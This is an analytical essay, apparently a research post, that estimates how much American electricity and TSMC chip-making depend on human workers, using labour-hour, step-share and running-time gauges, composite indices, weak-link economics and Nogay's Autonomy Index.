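No operator will send everyone home to measure N, because a full test would cut off customers, could damage equipment and might break the law. At a nuclear plant, the test would also give the wrong value for N. According to Farrar and colleagues, regulators would force a plant to close if it couldn't keep its critical operating staff, so the test would end when the crew fell below the legal minimum, however well the machines were running.

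Companies could still run hands-off drills. Staff would stay at their posts but act only when they judged that the service or its safety required it, and they would record each action and why they took it. If they did nothing for a week, the unattended running time would be at least a week under those conditions. If someone had to act on the third day, the company would learn which task to automate next.

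Short drills are weak evidence about long periods, however. If a system gets through 100 separate one-week drills without help, its weekly failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have only about a one in five chance of lasting a year. After 20 successful drills, the weekly failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Each drill would also begin with full stores and recently serviced machines. Companies could make the drills more demanding by starting just before a scheduled service or by stopping deliveries as well. They could also try removing one group of workers at a time, first in a simulator and then on site with the group standing by. NuScale could have continued its tests with smaller and smaller crews until one failed, which would have shown how many operators were too few as well as how many were enough.

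Drills can't cover the decades over which turbines and transformers wear out. The evidence for those periods comes from records of how long equipment has lasted with people maintaining it, which is probably longer than it would last without them.

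## Electricity and chip-making measured by each gauge

AI systems need electricity constantly and new chips every few years, so the power and chip-making industries are good test cases for the metrics. The electricity figures here are for the United States, and the chip figures are mostly for the Taiwanese company TSMC.

### Robots in power stations and chip factories

The usual robot density metric is undefined for electricity because power companies are not manufacturers. A version based on IFR's count of robots at utilities would probably be close to zero, because hardly any grid automation uses robotic arms.

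TSMC is a manufacturer, so its robot density is defined, but there seems to be no public count of its robots. Under IFR's definitions, a count would include the arms that move wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC prints chips) but probably not the vehicles that carry wafers around the factory, which are among the most important machines there.

### Eleven minutes per megawatt-hour

In round figures, the American electric power industry employs 400,000 people and generates 4.3 billion megawatt-hours a year. If each person works 2,000 hours,

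400,000 × 2,000 ÷ 4.3 billion = 0.19 hours per megawatt-hour

That is about 11 minutes of work for slightly more electricity than an average American household uses in a month.

The Economic Policy Institute's employment multipliers lead to a similar estimate. The institute counts 1.06 direct jobs for every million dollars of electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a million dollars buys 10,000 megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour takes about 13 minutes of direct work, or just over an hour when supplier jobs are included. Both estimates of direct labour leave out contractors, who do much of the tree-cutting and line construction for American utilities.

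Very little of this time is spent at the controls. Federal rules don't allow a reactor to run without four licensed operators. At a 1,000-megawatt reactor, which generates 1,000 megawatt-hours every hour, their work adds up to about 14 seconds per megawatt-hour, or roughly 2% of the industry's average.

### Ten steps from the mine to the power line

The table lists ten steps in supplying electricity, with a coal mine and a nuclear plant as examples. A step counts as automated only if nobody acts on it, on site or remotely. For steps marked "usual practice" in the last column, the classification is based on how grids generally work, not on a survey.

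| Step | Automated? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mine coal | No | 11.5 minutes of work per short ton in 2024 (National Mining Association) |
| Haul it by rail | No | Usually an engineer and a conductor on each train (Chansky and Schultz) |
| Control a reactor | No | Licensed operators at all times (eCFR) |
| Refuel and overhaul it | No | Several hundred extra people on site (Farrar and colleagues) |
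| Direct the regional grid | No | Seven people on duty in New York (Daily Energy Insider) |
| Adjust generators from second to second | Yes | Usual practice |
| Disconnect a faulty line | Yes | Usual practice |
| Switch equipment at a substation | No, but remote | Usual practice |
| Service substation equipment | No | Usual practice |
| Repair overhead lines | No | Few if any robots agile enough (Understanding AI) |

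The step share is 20%. Under a looser definition, where the only test is whether someone has to stand beside the equipment, switching substations and directing the grid would also count, and the share would be 40%.

Neither figure is very useful as a national statistic, because both depend on which power source the list starts from. A list that started from a solar farm would include no mining, hauling or refuelling, so it would score higher even with the same grid.

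### Automatic control and manual repair

Most American substations have nobody on site. Operators open and close the switches from a distant control room, and companies run wind farms, solar farms and many hydroelectric dams much the same way. But remote operation doesn't show how long electricity would flow if the control room were empty too, or if no crew could come when a transformer's cooling fan failed.

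The grid can clear some ordinary faults automatically, but people have to repair broken lines. Suppose a branch falls across an overhead line. A relay detects the surge in current and opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second. On many local lines, an automatic switch called a recloser waits briefly and reconnects the power. If the branch has dropped clear, the lights flicker and nobody has to do anything. If the wire is on the ground, the recloser tries a few times and then stays open. The line is dead until people arrive with a truck, cut away the branch and rejoin the wire.

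Better sensors would show the crew where to go, and remote switches could restore power to customers on either side of the break. Both improvements are valuable and would raise the step share of almost any list that included them, but the crew would still have to mend the wire.

A grid can survive some unrepaired damage because its operators normally keep enough spare capacity to lose any one major line or generator. Each unrepaired fault uses up some of that capacity. In a hypothetical region that could lose two lines without a blackout, and where a line failed every ten days on average, the third failure would come after about 30 days. A storm could cause all three failures in an afternoon. A grid's unattended running time would therefore depend on the weather and on how much spare equipment it started with, as well as on its software.

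In official statistics, utilities report how often and for how long customers lose power, but not how often people intervene. A lineman who replaces a cracked insulator before it fails, for example, has intervened without any customer noticing.

### Employees and wafers at TSMC

At the end of 2025 TSMC had 90,557 employees: 24,917 technicians, 44,690 professionals, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerks, and 9,582 managers. More than half of all employees had a master's degree or a doctorate, a degree of specialisation that headcount alone doesn't show.

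TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers that year. The hours in the table are based on an assumed 2,000 working hours per employee per year, as for electricity.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at year-end | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |
| Technicians at year-end | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Wafers shipped | 12.9 million | 15.0 million | +16% |
| Hours per wafer, all employees | 13.0 | 12.1 | −7% |
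| Hours per wafer, technicians only | 3.8 | 3.3 | −12% |

The injury figures in TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* offer a rough check on the 2,000 hours. The company reported 37 occupational injuries, equal to about 0.05% of its employees, and an injury frequency rate of 0.26. If the rate is per million hours worked, as is usual, the average employee worked about 1,900 hours.

TSMC seems to have needed 7% less labour per wafer in 2025 than in 2024, but it may not have automated anything. Its capacity grew from 16 to 17 million wafers in 2024 to 17 to 18 million in 2025, and the share of capacity it used rose from roughly 78% to 86%. Headcount grew at least as fast as capacity. A fab (a chip factory) needs most of its staff whether it is full or not, so labour per wafer falls when the fab runs closer to capacity.

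Hours per wafer would understate TSMC's improvement if its average wafer became harder to make. The company used 305 process technologies in 2025, and a wafer of its newest chips takes far more processing than a wafer of old ones. Chips of the 7-nanometre generation and newer brought in 74% of wafer revenue, up from 69%. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate the effect of product mix from the change in labour efficiency.

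The number of technicians is more informative here. It grew by only 2%, while the number of professionals grew by 10%. This would fit with machines taking over physical work and creating more engineering work, but it would also fit with TSMC hiring engineers for fabs and products that haven't started production yet.

### Comparing them in dollars

Labor hours per megawatt-hour and per wafer can't be compared directly because the units of output differ. Jobs per million dollars allow a comparison, though a poor one. TSMC had 0.74 employees per million dollars of sales in 2025, based on revenue of $122.4 billion. That is 30% fewer than the 1.06 direct jobs for American electricity. But the Economic Policy Institute's figure for the American semiconductor industry was 2.96 jobs, almost three times as many as for electricity.

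So chip-making relies on people either less than electricity does or much more, depending on whose chips are counted. Both figures could be accurate, because the American category includes simple, cheap components, while TSMC sells products that few others can make, at a gross margin of almost 60%. TSMC's employees per million dollars fell 20% from 0.93 in one year, mainly because revenue per wafer rose from about $7,000 to $8,200.

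With suppliers included, the American totals are close, at 5.29 jobs per million dollars for electricity and 5.71 for chips. These data include no comparable total for TSMC. Applying the American supplier ratio to TSMC would count much of its profit as payment for work, because its margins are so high.

Spending is a poor measure of dependence. For example, TSMC's net procurement of materials was NT$105.9 billion, or 2.8% of revenue, and three suppliers accounted for 55% of it. The figure appears to cover silicon wafers, chemicals, gases and similar supplies, but not chip-making machines.

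Yet a failure in that 2.8% can ruin the rest. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that impure gas reached TSMC's fab in Arizona after an outage at a plant run by the gas company Linde, and TSMC had to scrap millions of dollars' worth of wafers. (This is Steven Lee, not the Lee who debated Cotra.) The article cites an estimate that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though TSMC hasn't disclosed the details and other costs may have contributed.

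The same incident shows how the count of direct labour can depend on a contract. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but leaves them to Linde in Arizona, so the workers who look after the gas there count as Linde's employees. TSMC's headcount also excludes more than 1,800 security staff from outside firms.

### What moves through a fab without people

Advanced fabs have automated the routine movement of wafers almost completely. Wafers travel in sealed carriers that usually hold up to 25. A vehicle on a ceiling rail takes each carrier to the right machine and lowers it onto a shelf at the front. A robot arm inside the machine takes out a wafer and returns it after processing. Dispatching software then chooses the next machine, and another vehicle collects the carrier. A wafer may go through this cycle many hundreds of times over several months.

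Engineers call this an automated material handling system. TSMC has been extending its system to connect separate fab areas, so that it can send wafers to idle machines in other parts of the site. It has also designed a new carrier for the packaging plants where it joins finished chips together, and added AI to the dispatching software. Other AI tools look for defects in wafers, estimate measurements without taking them and detect failing equipment.

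Automatic transport also adds equipment that may need repair. TSMC is developing a system to protect its transport equipment from earthquakes and speed its recovery. If the ceiling vehicles stopped, people might be able to push some carriers on trolleys, but a fab designed around the vehicles could hardly keep up its normal output that way.

### What technicians, engineers and suppliers still do

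Technicians clean the chambers in which gases etch or coat the wafers, replace worn seals and pumps, and respond when a machine stops. Process engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows and exposure times. They also trace defects to their causes, which can be hard because a small change at one step may do no visible harm until hundreds of steps later. Staff from the equipment makers install the machines and do many of the more difficult repairs. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, can take months to set up, and the people who do this appear in ASML's headcount, not TSMC's.

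TSMC doesn't publish how its technicians divide their time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 3.3 hours per wafer goes into repairs. The company does say that it is introducing more robots "to comprehensively boost personnel productivity" and using smart wearable devices to let remote teams work together. The wearables seem to let an expert in one place guide someone at a machine in another. If so, the arrangement resembles Forethought's stage of AI-directed labour, except that a human expert gives the directions. Each site would need fewer experts but would still need someone at the machine.

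A ten-step list for a fab could include four steps that machines do, which are carrying wafers, choosing the next machine, processing the wafers and measuring them. The other six could be receiving supplies, tuning the process, tracing unfamiliar defects, and servicing, repairing and installing machines, all of which involve people. That gives a step share of 40%, twice the figure for electricity. If "processing the wafers" were split into a thousand steps, which would fairly describe how an advanced chip is made, the share would be over 99%.

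The chip industry calls some interventions "assists", meaning stoppages that someone or something outside the machine can clear without replacing parts. Equipment makers often quote a machine's "mean time between assists". These figures exclude breakdowns and scheduled servicing, and fabs and their suppliers keep them private.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long it would take to restart the fabs if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished. Lee thinks it might take decades with only the machines and textbooks, because much of the workers' knowledge is unwritten. Cotra expects AIs to have already learned that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, or to recover it by trial and error.

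Lee wasn't sure that automating a fab would pay. A company would save thousands of salaries, but he doubted that a fab would run dramatically faster without its workers, and he assumed that most of the routine tasks were already automated. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. But he suspected that the main obstacle to building them in America was that the Taiwanese experts' unwritten knowledge is hard to pass on, which would also make it hard to train an AI on.

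An earlier attempt by TSMC to move its knowledge abroad began in 1996, when it decided to open a joint-venture fab called WaferTech in Washington State. Patel and colleagues report that it took four years to get operations there running normally, and that profit margins stayed 20 to 25% below those on identical products made in Taiwan. These problems arose even though all the experts were alive and able to travel. But the difficulties also included high costs and friction between local managers and headquarters, so unwritten knowledge explains only some of the delay.

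The Arizona fab went better. TSMC decided to build it in 2020 and began volume production at the end of 2024. The head of the Arizona business said that its early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues add that the process had already been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers had optimised the settings before anyone copied them. The first products were also mostly small chips, which are easier to make without defects.

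This helps Cotra's argument somewhat, because it suggests that TSMC can transfer many settings once it has found them. But TSMC also brought in contractors from Taiwan to build the fab, and Patel and colleagues say that the supply of Taiwanese engineers who can start up a foreign fab is limited. They also say that restoring advanced chip-making "from zero" would take decades. That matches Lee's guess, although they mean losing the production capacity itself, which is a worse disaster than losing only the staff.

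TSMC also writes down much more than Lee's example implies. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company says it is using simple programming tools to turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures in its software. An AI with access to these records would start with far more than a textbook. But a trade secret may make sense only to somebody who has worked on the machine. TSMC evidently doesn't rely on documents alone, since it gave its employees an average of 90 hours of training in 2025, though some of that covered subjects such as workplace conduct.

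Trial and error would be slow for the AI as well. Suppose a wafer takes three months to go through the fab and some defects show up only in the final tests. Four rounds of experiments would then take a year if each depended on the results of the one before. The AI could test many settings in each round and check some steps within hours by measuring the wafer right after each one, but it couldn't make the wafers finish sooner. This suggests that a very capable AI with good records and working machines could restart production in months or a few years. Decades seem more likely if the people who build and repair the machines are gone too, as they are in Lee's scenario, which removes the entire industry.

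A chip-maker could test part of this dispute without stopping a fab. It could give one machine to capable engineers who have all its documents but have never worked on it, forbid them to talk to its usual crew, and measure how long they take to produce acceptable wafers. An AI directing an unskilled technician could then attempt the same task. The difference between those times and the usual crew's time would measure the unwritten knowledge, at least for that machine.

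### Crews, places and running times

Neither electricity nor chip-making has a measured minimum workforce. A rough estimate for controlling the high-voltage grid can start from New York, where seven operators are on duty for almost 20 million people. At that ratio, the whole United States would have about 120 operators on duty, and filling those posts around the clock would take about 500. This estimate leaves out all power stations and local utilities, and grids in other states may be staffed differently.

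For chips there is only an upper figure. If all of TSMC's technicians worked in rotating shifts, about 5,900 of them would be on duty at any hour. A fab could presumably get through a bad month with fewer by postponing training, improvements and some of the servicing. The figure doesn't include the people who supply the fabs. Even TSMC's entire staff would be less than half a percent of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess for the whole AI supply chain.

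Chip-making workers are far more concentrated than the line crews who maintain the American grid. About 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, where all its fabs are within three hours of each other by car, and a senior executive says the company can get anything it needs within an hour. A few well-staffed towns could in principle look after much of the world's advanced chip-making for a while, but the grid needs crews across the continent. One drawback of this concentration is that TSMC's Arizona fab still relies on supplies and engineering from Asia, and most of the company's raw-material suppliers have no plants in Arizona.

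Unattended running times are unavailable for both the grid and chip fabs. But a fab can't run without power, so unless it has its own generators and fuel, it can run unattended for at most as long as the grid can. The fab's time is probably much shorter, since a single failed pump or bad batch of gas can stop part of the line.

### The two cases side by side

| Gauge | American electricity | Advanced chips |
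|---|---|---|
| Robot density | Unavailable (undefined by the usual formula) | Unavailable |
| Direct hours per unit | Estimated: 0.19 per megawatt-hour | Estimated: 12 per wafer at TSMC |
| Direct jobs per $1 million | Estimated: 1.06 | Measured: 0.74 at TSMC |
| Embodied jobs per $1 million | Estimated: 5.29 | Estimated: 5.71 for the American industry |
| Step share | Estimated: 20% | Estimated: 40% |
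| Intervention rate | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Minimum workforce | Unavailable (estimated for grid control only: 120 on duty) | Unavailable |
| Unattended running time | Unavailable | Unavailable (no longer than its power supply lasts) |

Chip-making is closer than electricity to running without people when measured by direct jobs per dollar at TSMC or by step share. Electricity is slightly ahead on embodied labour, but the margin is too small to trust. It is almost certainly ahead on unattended running time too, though nobody has measured this.

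Chip-making scores higher on step share because a fab is an enclosed building designed around machines. The same standard task recurs hundreds of times, and repairs make up only a few of the listed steps. Much of the grid is outdoors, where trees, ice and vehicles damage it in ways that differ each time. But the grid can keep running after losing a line, while a fab's wafers are worthless unless nearly all of its processes stay within very narrow limits. The step share doesn't measure this difference in tolerance, which would show up quickly in an unattended run.

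The ranking also depends on whether we measure the industry or what it supplies. If every fab stopped today, the chips already in data centres would keep working, perhaps for years, so an AI population could get through the next month without anyone at TSMC. It would need the grid for that whole month, except when its batteries and backup generators could cover its needs. Over twenty years it would need both industries, along with the equipment makers and the people who know how to start their machines.

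## Composite indices weighted by sector

Chip-making looks closer than electricity to running without people on some metrics and further from it on others, so a single ranking requires combining the metrics. A composite index converts several indicators to a common scale, weights each one and merges them into one number. For infrastructure, the builder would score each sector on how far it can run without people, then combine the sector scores.

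The standard guide to building such indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composite indices, on subjects such as competitiveness and sustainability. It also describes an old dispute about whether they are worth having. "Aggregators" believe a summary number can capture something real and get policymakers' attention. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a table of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary.

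### Choosing the indicators

The OECD advises people who build composite indices to define what they want to measure before they look at what data exist. For infrastructure, that means choosing the service, the level of output and how long it must run without workers. An index of whether AI data centres could last a month without people would hardly need to include mining, but it would need to if the period were twenty years.

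It also warns against mixing inputs with results. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products but not research spending. Robot density is an input, and unattended running time is a result. An index that included both would give a sector credit for buying robots even if they didn't help it run longer without workers.

Two indicators can also measure nearly the same thing. Intervention rates and machines per remote operator overlap a good deal, so an index that gave each a quarter of the weight would give remote help about half. Checking for correlation helps, but someone still has to judge whether correlated indicators capture different aspects of the subject. The OECD's example is the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003.

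*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides the closest thing to ready-made sector scores. It estimates the share of tasks that machines do in several American sectors. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks each sector needs and rate how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. They then averaged the ratings, counting every task equally. The recent shares range from about 50% in retail to more than 85% in computers and electronics.

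Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and warn in their draft that the numbers may change. Like the closely related step share, these shares depend on how finely the chatbot divided the work. The individual sectors covered are agriculture, computers, cars, retail and software, but not power, water or mining.

### Filling the gaps

An index needs a score for every sector, but for electricity and chip-making most of the useful figures don't exist. Index builders often estimate missing values, a practice called imputation. The simplest method is to use the average of the available values.

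Suppose power scores 0.9, chips score 0.8, and nobody has measured mining. Filling the gap with the average gives mining 0.85 and leaves the index at 0.85. If mining's true score is 0.1, the estimate hides the fact that mining is the sector most likely to stop the others. The OECD quotes two statisticians who call imputation "both seductive and dangerous" because it can make users believe that the data are complete.

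Most imputation methods assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. That assumption is doubtful here, because companies that depend heavily on people may be less likely to report it, just as high-income households are less likely to report their income. The self-driving companies that refused Senator Markey's requests may be an example. According to the OECD, no statistical test can detect this kind of gap from the data alone, so it seems safer to leave the score blank and publish no total.

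### Putting everything on one scale

Hours per ton and days of running time have different units, so the builder has to rescale them before combining them. A common method sets the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1:

score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

This method scores each sector only relative to the others. If three sectors could run unattended for 2, 10 and 30 days, they would score 0, 0.29 and 1. Adding a fourth sector that could run for 300 days would cut the 30-day sector's score from 1 to 0.09, although nothing about that sector had changed. A score of 1 would show only that a sector could run unattended longer than the others, not that it could do without people.

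Measuring each sector against a fixed target works better. If the target is 30 days, a sector's score can be the fraction of those 30 days that it would last, up to a maximum of 1. The first three sectors would then score 0.07, 0.33 and 1, and adding the fourth would not change those scores.

### Where the weights come from

Most composite indices give every indicator the same weight, which implies that all of them matter equally. Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the builder divides the economy into sectors. If power generation, transmission and distribution count as three sectors and mining counts as one, electricity gets three times the weight of mining. The OECD describes all weights as essentially value judgements, including those derived statistically.

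Value added, an obvious basis for sector weights because national accounts include it, reflects prices and profits rather than how essential a sector is. TSMC's high margins would give chip-making a large weight, while the gas that can ruin its wafers would count for very little. A rise in chip prices would increase chip-making's weight even if chips had become no more essential.

Weighting by employment can make the index fall when a sector automates, although employment seems more relevant to an index about dependence on people. Suppose power and mining each employ 100 people and score 0.9 and 0.1, so the index is 0.50. The power companies then automate half their jobs, and their score rises to 0.95. With only 50 workers, power now has a third of the weight, and the index falls to 0.38. Fixing the weights at base-year values avoids this, though they gradually go out of date.

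An input-output table could supply weights based on a sector's position in the supply network. One option is to weight each sector by its total sales, including sales to other firms, which gives suppliers of materials more weight than weighting by value added would. This is an improvement, but sales still measure how much customers spend on an input, not whether they could manage without it.

Experts can judge the weights directly through a "budget allocation", in which each expert divides 100 points among the sectors and the averages become the weights. The OECD thinks this works best with at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people become inconsistent when they compare more. It also recommends experts on the whole subject over specialists in its parts. A panel of mining engineers might be right about mines but have little idea how long a chip factory could last without new quartz.

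Experts will probably give more points to sectors they consider more important. But in a weighted average, the weights determine how much a gain in one sector offsets a loss in another. If power has a weight of 0.5 and mining 0.1, a fall of 0.1 in power's score cancels out a rise of 0.5 in mining's. An expert who gave power five times as many points as mining may not have intended that trade-off.

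### Three ways of combining the scores

Consider a hypothetical index with three sectors, in which power scores 0.9, chips 0.8 and mining 0.1. If wᵢ is a sector's weight and sᵢ its score, the builder could use

arithmetic mean = the sum of wᵢ × sᵢ

geometric mean = the product of sᵢ^wᵢ

minimum = the lowest sᵢ

The table gives the results with equal weights, and with weights of 0.5 for power, 0.4 for chips and 0.1 for mining.

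| | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The same three scores therefore support a headline figure of anything from 10% to 78%.

In an arithmetic mean, a gain in one sector makes up for a loss in another at a constant rate. With equal weights, if mining's score fell from 0.1 to zero and power's rose from 0.9 to 1, the index would stay at 0.60. Such offsetting makes much less sense for these sectors than for exam subjects, because power stations and chip factories need what the mines produce.

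The geometric mean lets high scores in some sectors partly offset a low score in another, but the lower that score is, the harder it is to offset. If mining's score halved, power and chips couldn't make up for it under equal weights even if both rose to 1. If any sector scores zero, the whole index is zero.

Even a geometric mean can hide a failing sector if that sector's weight is small. With a weight of 0.1, halving mining's score lowers the index by only 7%. If mining's score fell to 0.001, the index would still be 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.42 it reaches with equal weights and a mining score of 0.1.

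The OECD illustrates the difference between arithmetic and geometric means with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the second country's 6s to 7 increases its geometric mean by 4%. Using the geometric mean therefore gives a government that wants a better score good reason to work on its weakest area.

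The minimum uses no weights, and a high score in one sector can't offset a low score in another. It is the correct rule under one set of assumptions. Suppose each score is the fraction of a year that a sector can run without people, and mining scores 0.1, or about five weeks. If the other sectors need fresh ore every day and have no other source, the whole chain lasts about five weeks, however long the power stations could have continued.

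The minimum depends on a single score, so any error in that score passes directly into the index, and progress in other sectors doesn't change the index. Splitting a sector whose score is an average can also lower the index but never raise it. If mining's 0.1 is an average of 0.19 for surface mines and 0.01 for underground ones, splitting the sector in two lowers the index from 0.10 to 0.01.

### Weak links

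Economists have studied the same choice in estimating how much an economy gains when machines take over some of its tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls tasks "weak links" when a shortage of one limits total output. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

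The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can replace less of another. It gives a general formula that includes all three rules:

index = (the sum of wᵢ × sᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

This approaches the arithmetic mean as σ grows very large, the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, and the minimum as σ approaches 0. The disagreement about how to combine the scores is therefore mostly about the value of σ, which is at least partly an empirical question.

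Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They cite a review in which estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour averaged 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower. They also note that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would presumably have spent a larger share on them as they got cheaper.

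With σ at 0.3, the hypothetical index is 0.16 with equal weights and 0.26 with unequal ones, far below the geometric means of 0.42 and 0.69. These figures are only a rough guide, because the estimates describe quantities of capital and labour in economies with human workers, and nobody has estimated an elasticity between autonomy scores. But they suggest that even the geometric mean is too high.

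The same elasticity means that large advances in a few tasks raise total output surprisingly little. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work is a third of the economy and imagine that machines become infinitely productive at all of it. In this scenario, output rises by less than a fifth, because the other two thirds still limit it.

### O-rings and the last human task

Jones and Tonetti trace the idea of weak links partly to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one bad task spoils the work done on the others. An equal-weighted geometric mean is in effect an O-ring index, because it ranks systems in the same order as multiplying their scores would.

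The theory helps explain why companies keep people in a few jobs after automating the rest. Suppose a product takes ten tasks and workers do each one correctly 99% of the time, so about 90% of the products are good. If a cheap machine took over one task and did it correctly only 90% of the time, the share of good products would fall to 82%, and the company would lose about a tenth of its sales to save one wage.

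When a product requires ten tasks and a person does one of them, that person becomes more valuable as the machines doing the other nine improve. If the machines do each task with 90% reliability, only 39% of products get through all nine undamaged. At 99% reliability, 91% do, so a mistake in the tenth task is more than twice as likely to spoil a good product. This gives the company a stronger reason both to employ somebody careful for that task and to develop a machine that can do it well.

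This fits Lee's expectation that people will keep the last small part of many jobs. It also means that a high average score is weak evidence that people have become unnecessary, since a well-run company may raise its average for years without automating the tasks that would stop production if no one did them.

Most of this literature is about growth, where weak links reassure people who worry about AI moving too fast. Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. An index of infrastructure without people is about that kind of harm.

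### Why a sector's sales understate its loss

Weighting sectors by their sales has some support in economic theory. Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, concerns the effect of a small productivity change in one sector of an efficient economy. The formula, in the notation of Baqaee and Farhi, is

d log TFP = the sum of λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

TFP is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. The term d log Aᵢ is the proportional change in the productivity of sector i, and λᵢ is the sector's sales as a share of GDP. If a sector's sales are 3% of GDP and its productivity falls by 10%, the economy's TFP falls by about 0.3%.

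According to EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, a summary of Baqaee and Farhi's work, the American electricity industry and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP. Hulten's theorem therefore treats small shocks to the two as equally serious. This is hard to believe for a large shock, because shoppers can go to another supermarket, while most of the economy stops without electricity.

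In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extended Hulten's theorem to large shocks. They found that the effect of a large shock on total output depends on details that sales don't capture, such as how easily firms can replace an input and whether workers and equipment can move to where they are needed. A large negative shock can reduce output much more than an equally large positive shock would raise it.

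The gap grows quickly. Suppose, for example, that electricity is 3% of the economy, everything else stays in place, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3.

| Electricity lost | Output lost, by sales share | Output lost, with an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 58% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 100% |

The sales share is nearly right for a 10% loss of electricity but wrong by a factor of more than thirty for a complete loss. A 50% increase in electricity would add only 0.8% to output. The example is crude, since a real economy would save the remaining power for its most important uses, but arguments about running without people concern the severe losses in the bottom rows of the table.

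In a 2017 draft of their paper, Baqaee and Farhi estimated the effect of the 1970s oil shocks. The sales-share method gave a loss of 0.7% of world GDP, and allowing for the next level of detail raised it to 2.4%. Oil never came close to running out in that decade, so losing the workers who produce an input would be a far larger shock.

When an input becomes scarce and is hard to replace, its price rises so much that customers spend a larger share of their money on it. NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* describes such changes in sales shares as the key statistic for judging large shocks, with oil as the example. Someone building an infrastructure index could look at past shortages of power, chips or purified gases and give more weight to inputs whose share of spending jumped. This method only works for inputs that have had a serious shortage.

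### How weak links soften over time

A pure minimum is arguably too strict. Over a few years, firms can find new suppliers, use different materials or redesign a product to avoid the scarce input. Steelmakers short of ore can melt more scrap, for example. A mine that stops operating might then matter much less than its place in today's supply chain implies.

Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this. In their model, the tasks are permanent but the ways of doing them change, as when farmers tilled the soil first by hand, then with an ox and later with a satellite-guided tractor. They also note that capital replaces labour more easily once firms can change which tasks machines do, so the elasticity is higher over decades than it is with a fixed division of work.

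Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks they should go further. In their model, new ideas improve productivity in all tasks together, but Coey argues that in practice companies would have a strong financial incentive to direct research at the tasks that hold everything else back. AI systems that work like additional employees could also ease the shortage of human labour directly. Coey offers these as suggestions, without a model to test them.

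I expect Coey is right about the incentive. But it depends on engineers, investors and customers being there to respond to it, so it mainly affects how soon the last human tasks will disappear. If the people left suddenly, machines would have to redesign the supply chain with whatever they had at the time, before the stocks ran out.

Each sector's score can account for stocks and substitutes. If mining can last 0.1 years without people and its customers hold three months of ore, mining's score should be 0.35, because the rest of the chain can continue for that many years. A sector wouldn't limit the chain at all if the chain could replace its output within the running time. The minimum of these adjusted scores is stricter than an average, but it no longer implies that the chain fails as soon as a mine stops.

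The adjusted scores would depend heavily on the running time. Power would probably score lowest over a month, while mining could well score lowest over twenty years. An index without a stated running time combines these results into a number that isn't accurate for either period.

### Nogay's Autonomy Index

Nogay (2026), an engineer at Bursa Uludag University in Turkey, proposes much of the mathematics for such an index in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*. Nogay wanted to judge whether AI is becoming a "general-purpose technology" like steam power or electricity, and argues that this depends on how much decision-making AI takes over in critical infrastructure and how deeply it is built into those systems.

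The Autonomy Index, AIx, is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

AIx = (D + E + R + M) ÷ 4

D is the share of operating decisions the system carries out without a person overriding them. E is the extent to which it acts on its decisions by itself, R is how well it adapts in real time, and M is how much it can modify its own model.

The infrastructure coupling coefficient, ICC, multiplies three more scores:

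ICC = Eₚ × Dₚ × Pₚ

Nogay considers AI's penetration of energy infrastructure, its dependence on data infrastructure and its embedding in physical systems. Nogay then multiplies two results to get a "technological transition potential", TTP = AIx × ICC. A technology qualifies when its TTP exceeds a threshold, τ.

| | Nogay's label | AIx | ICC | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | ANAI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
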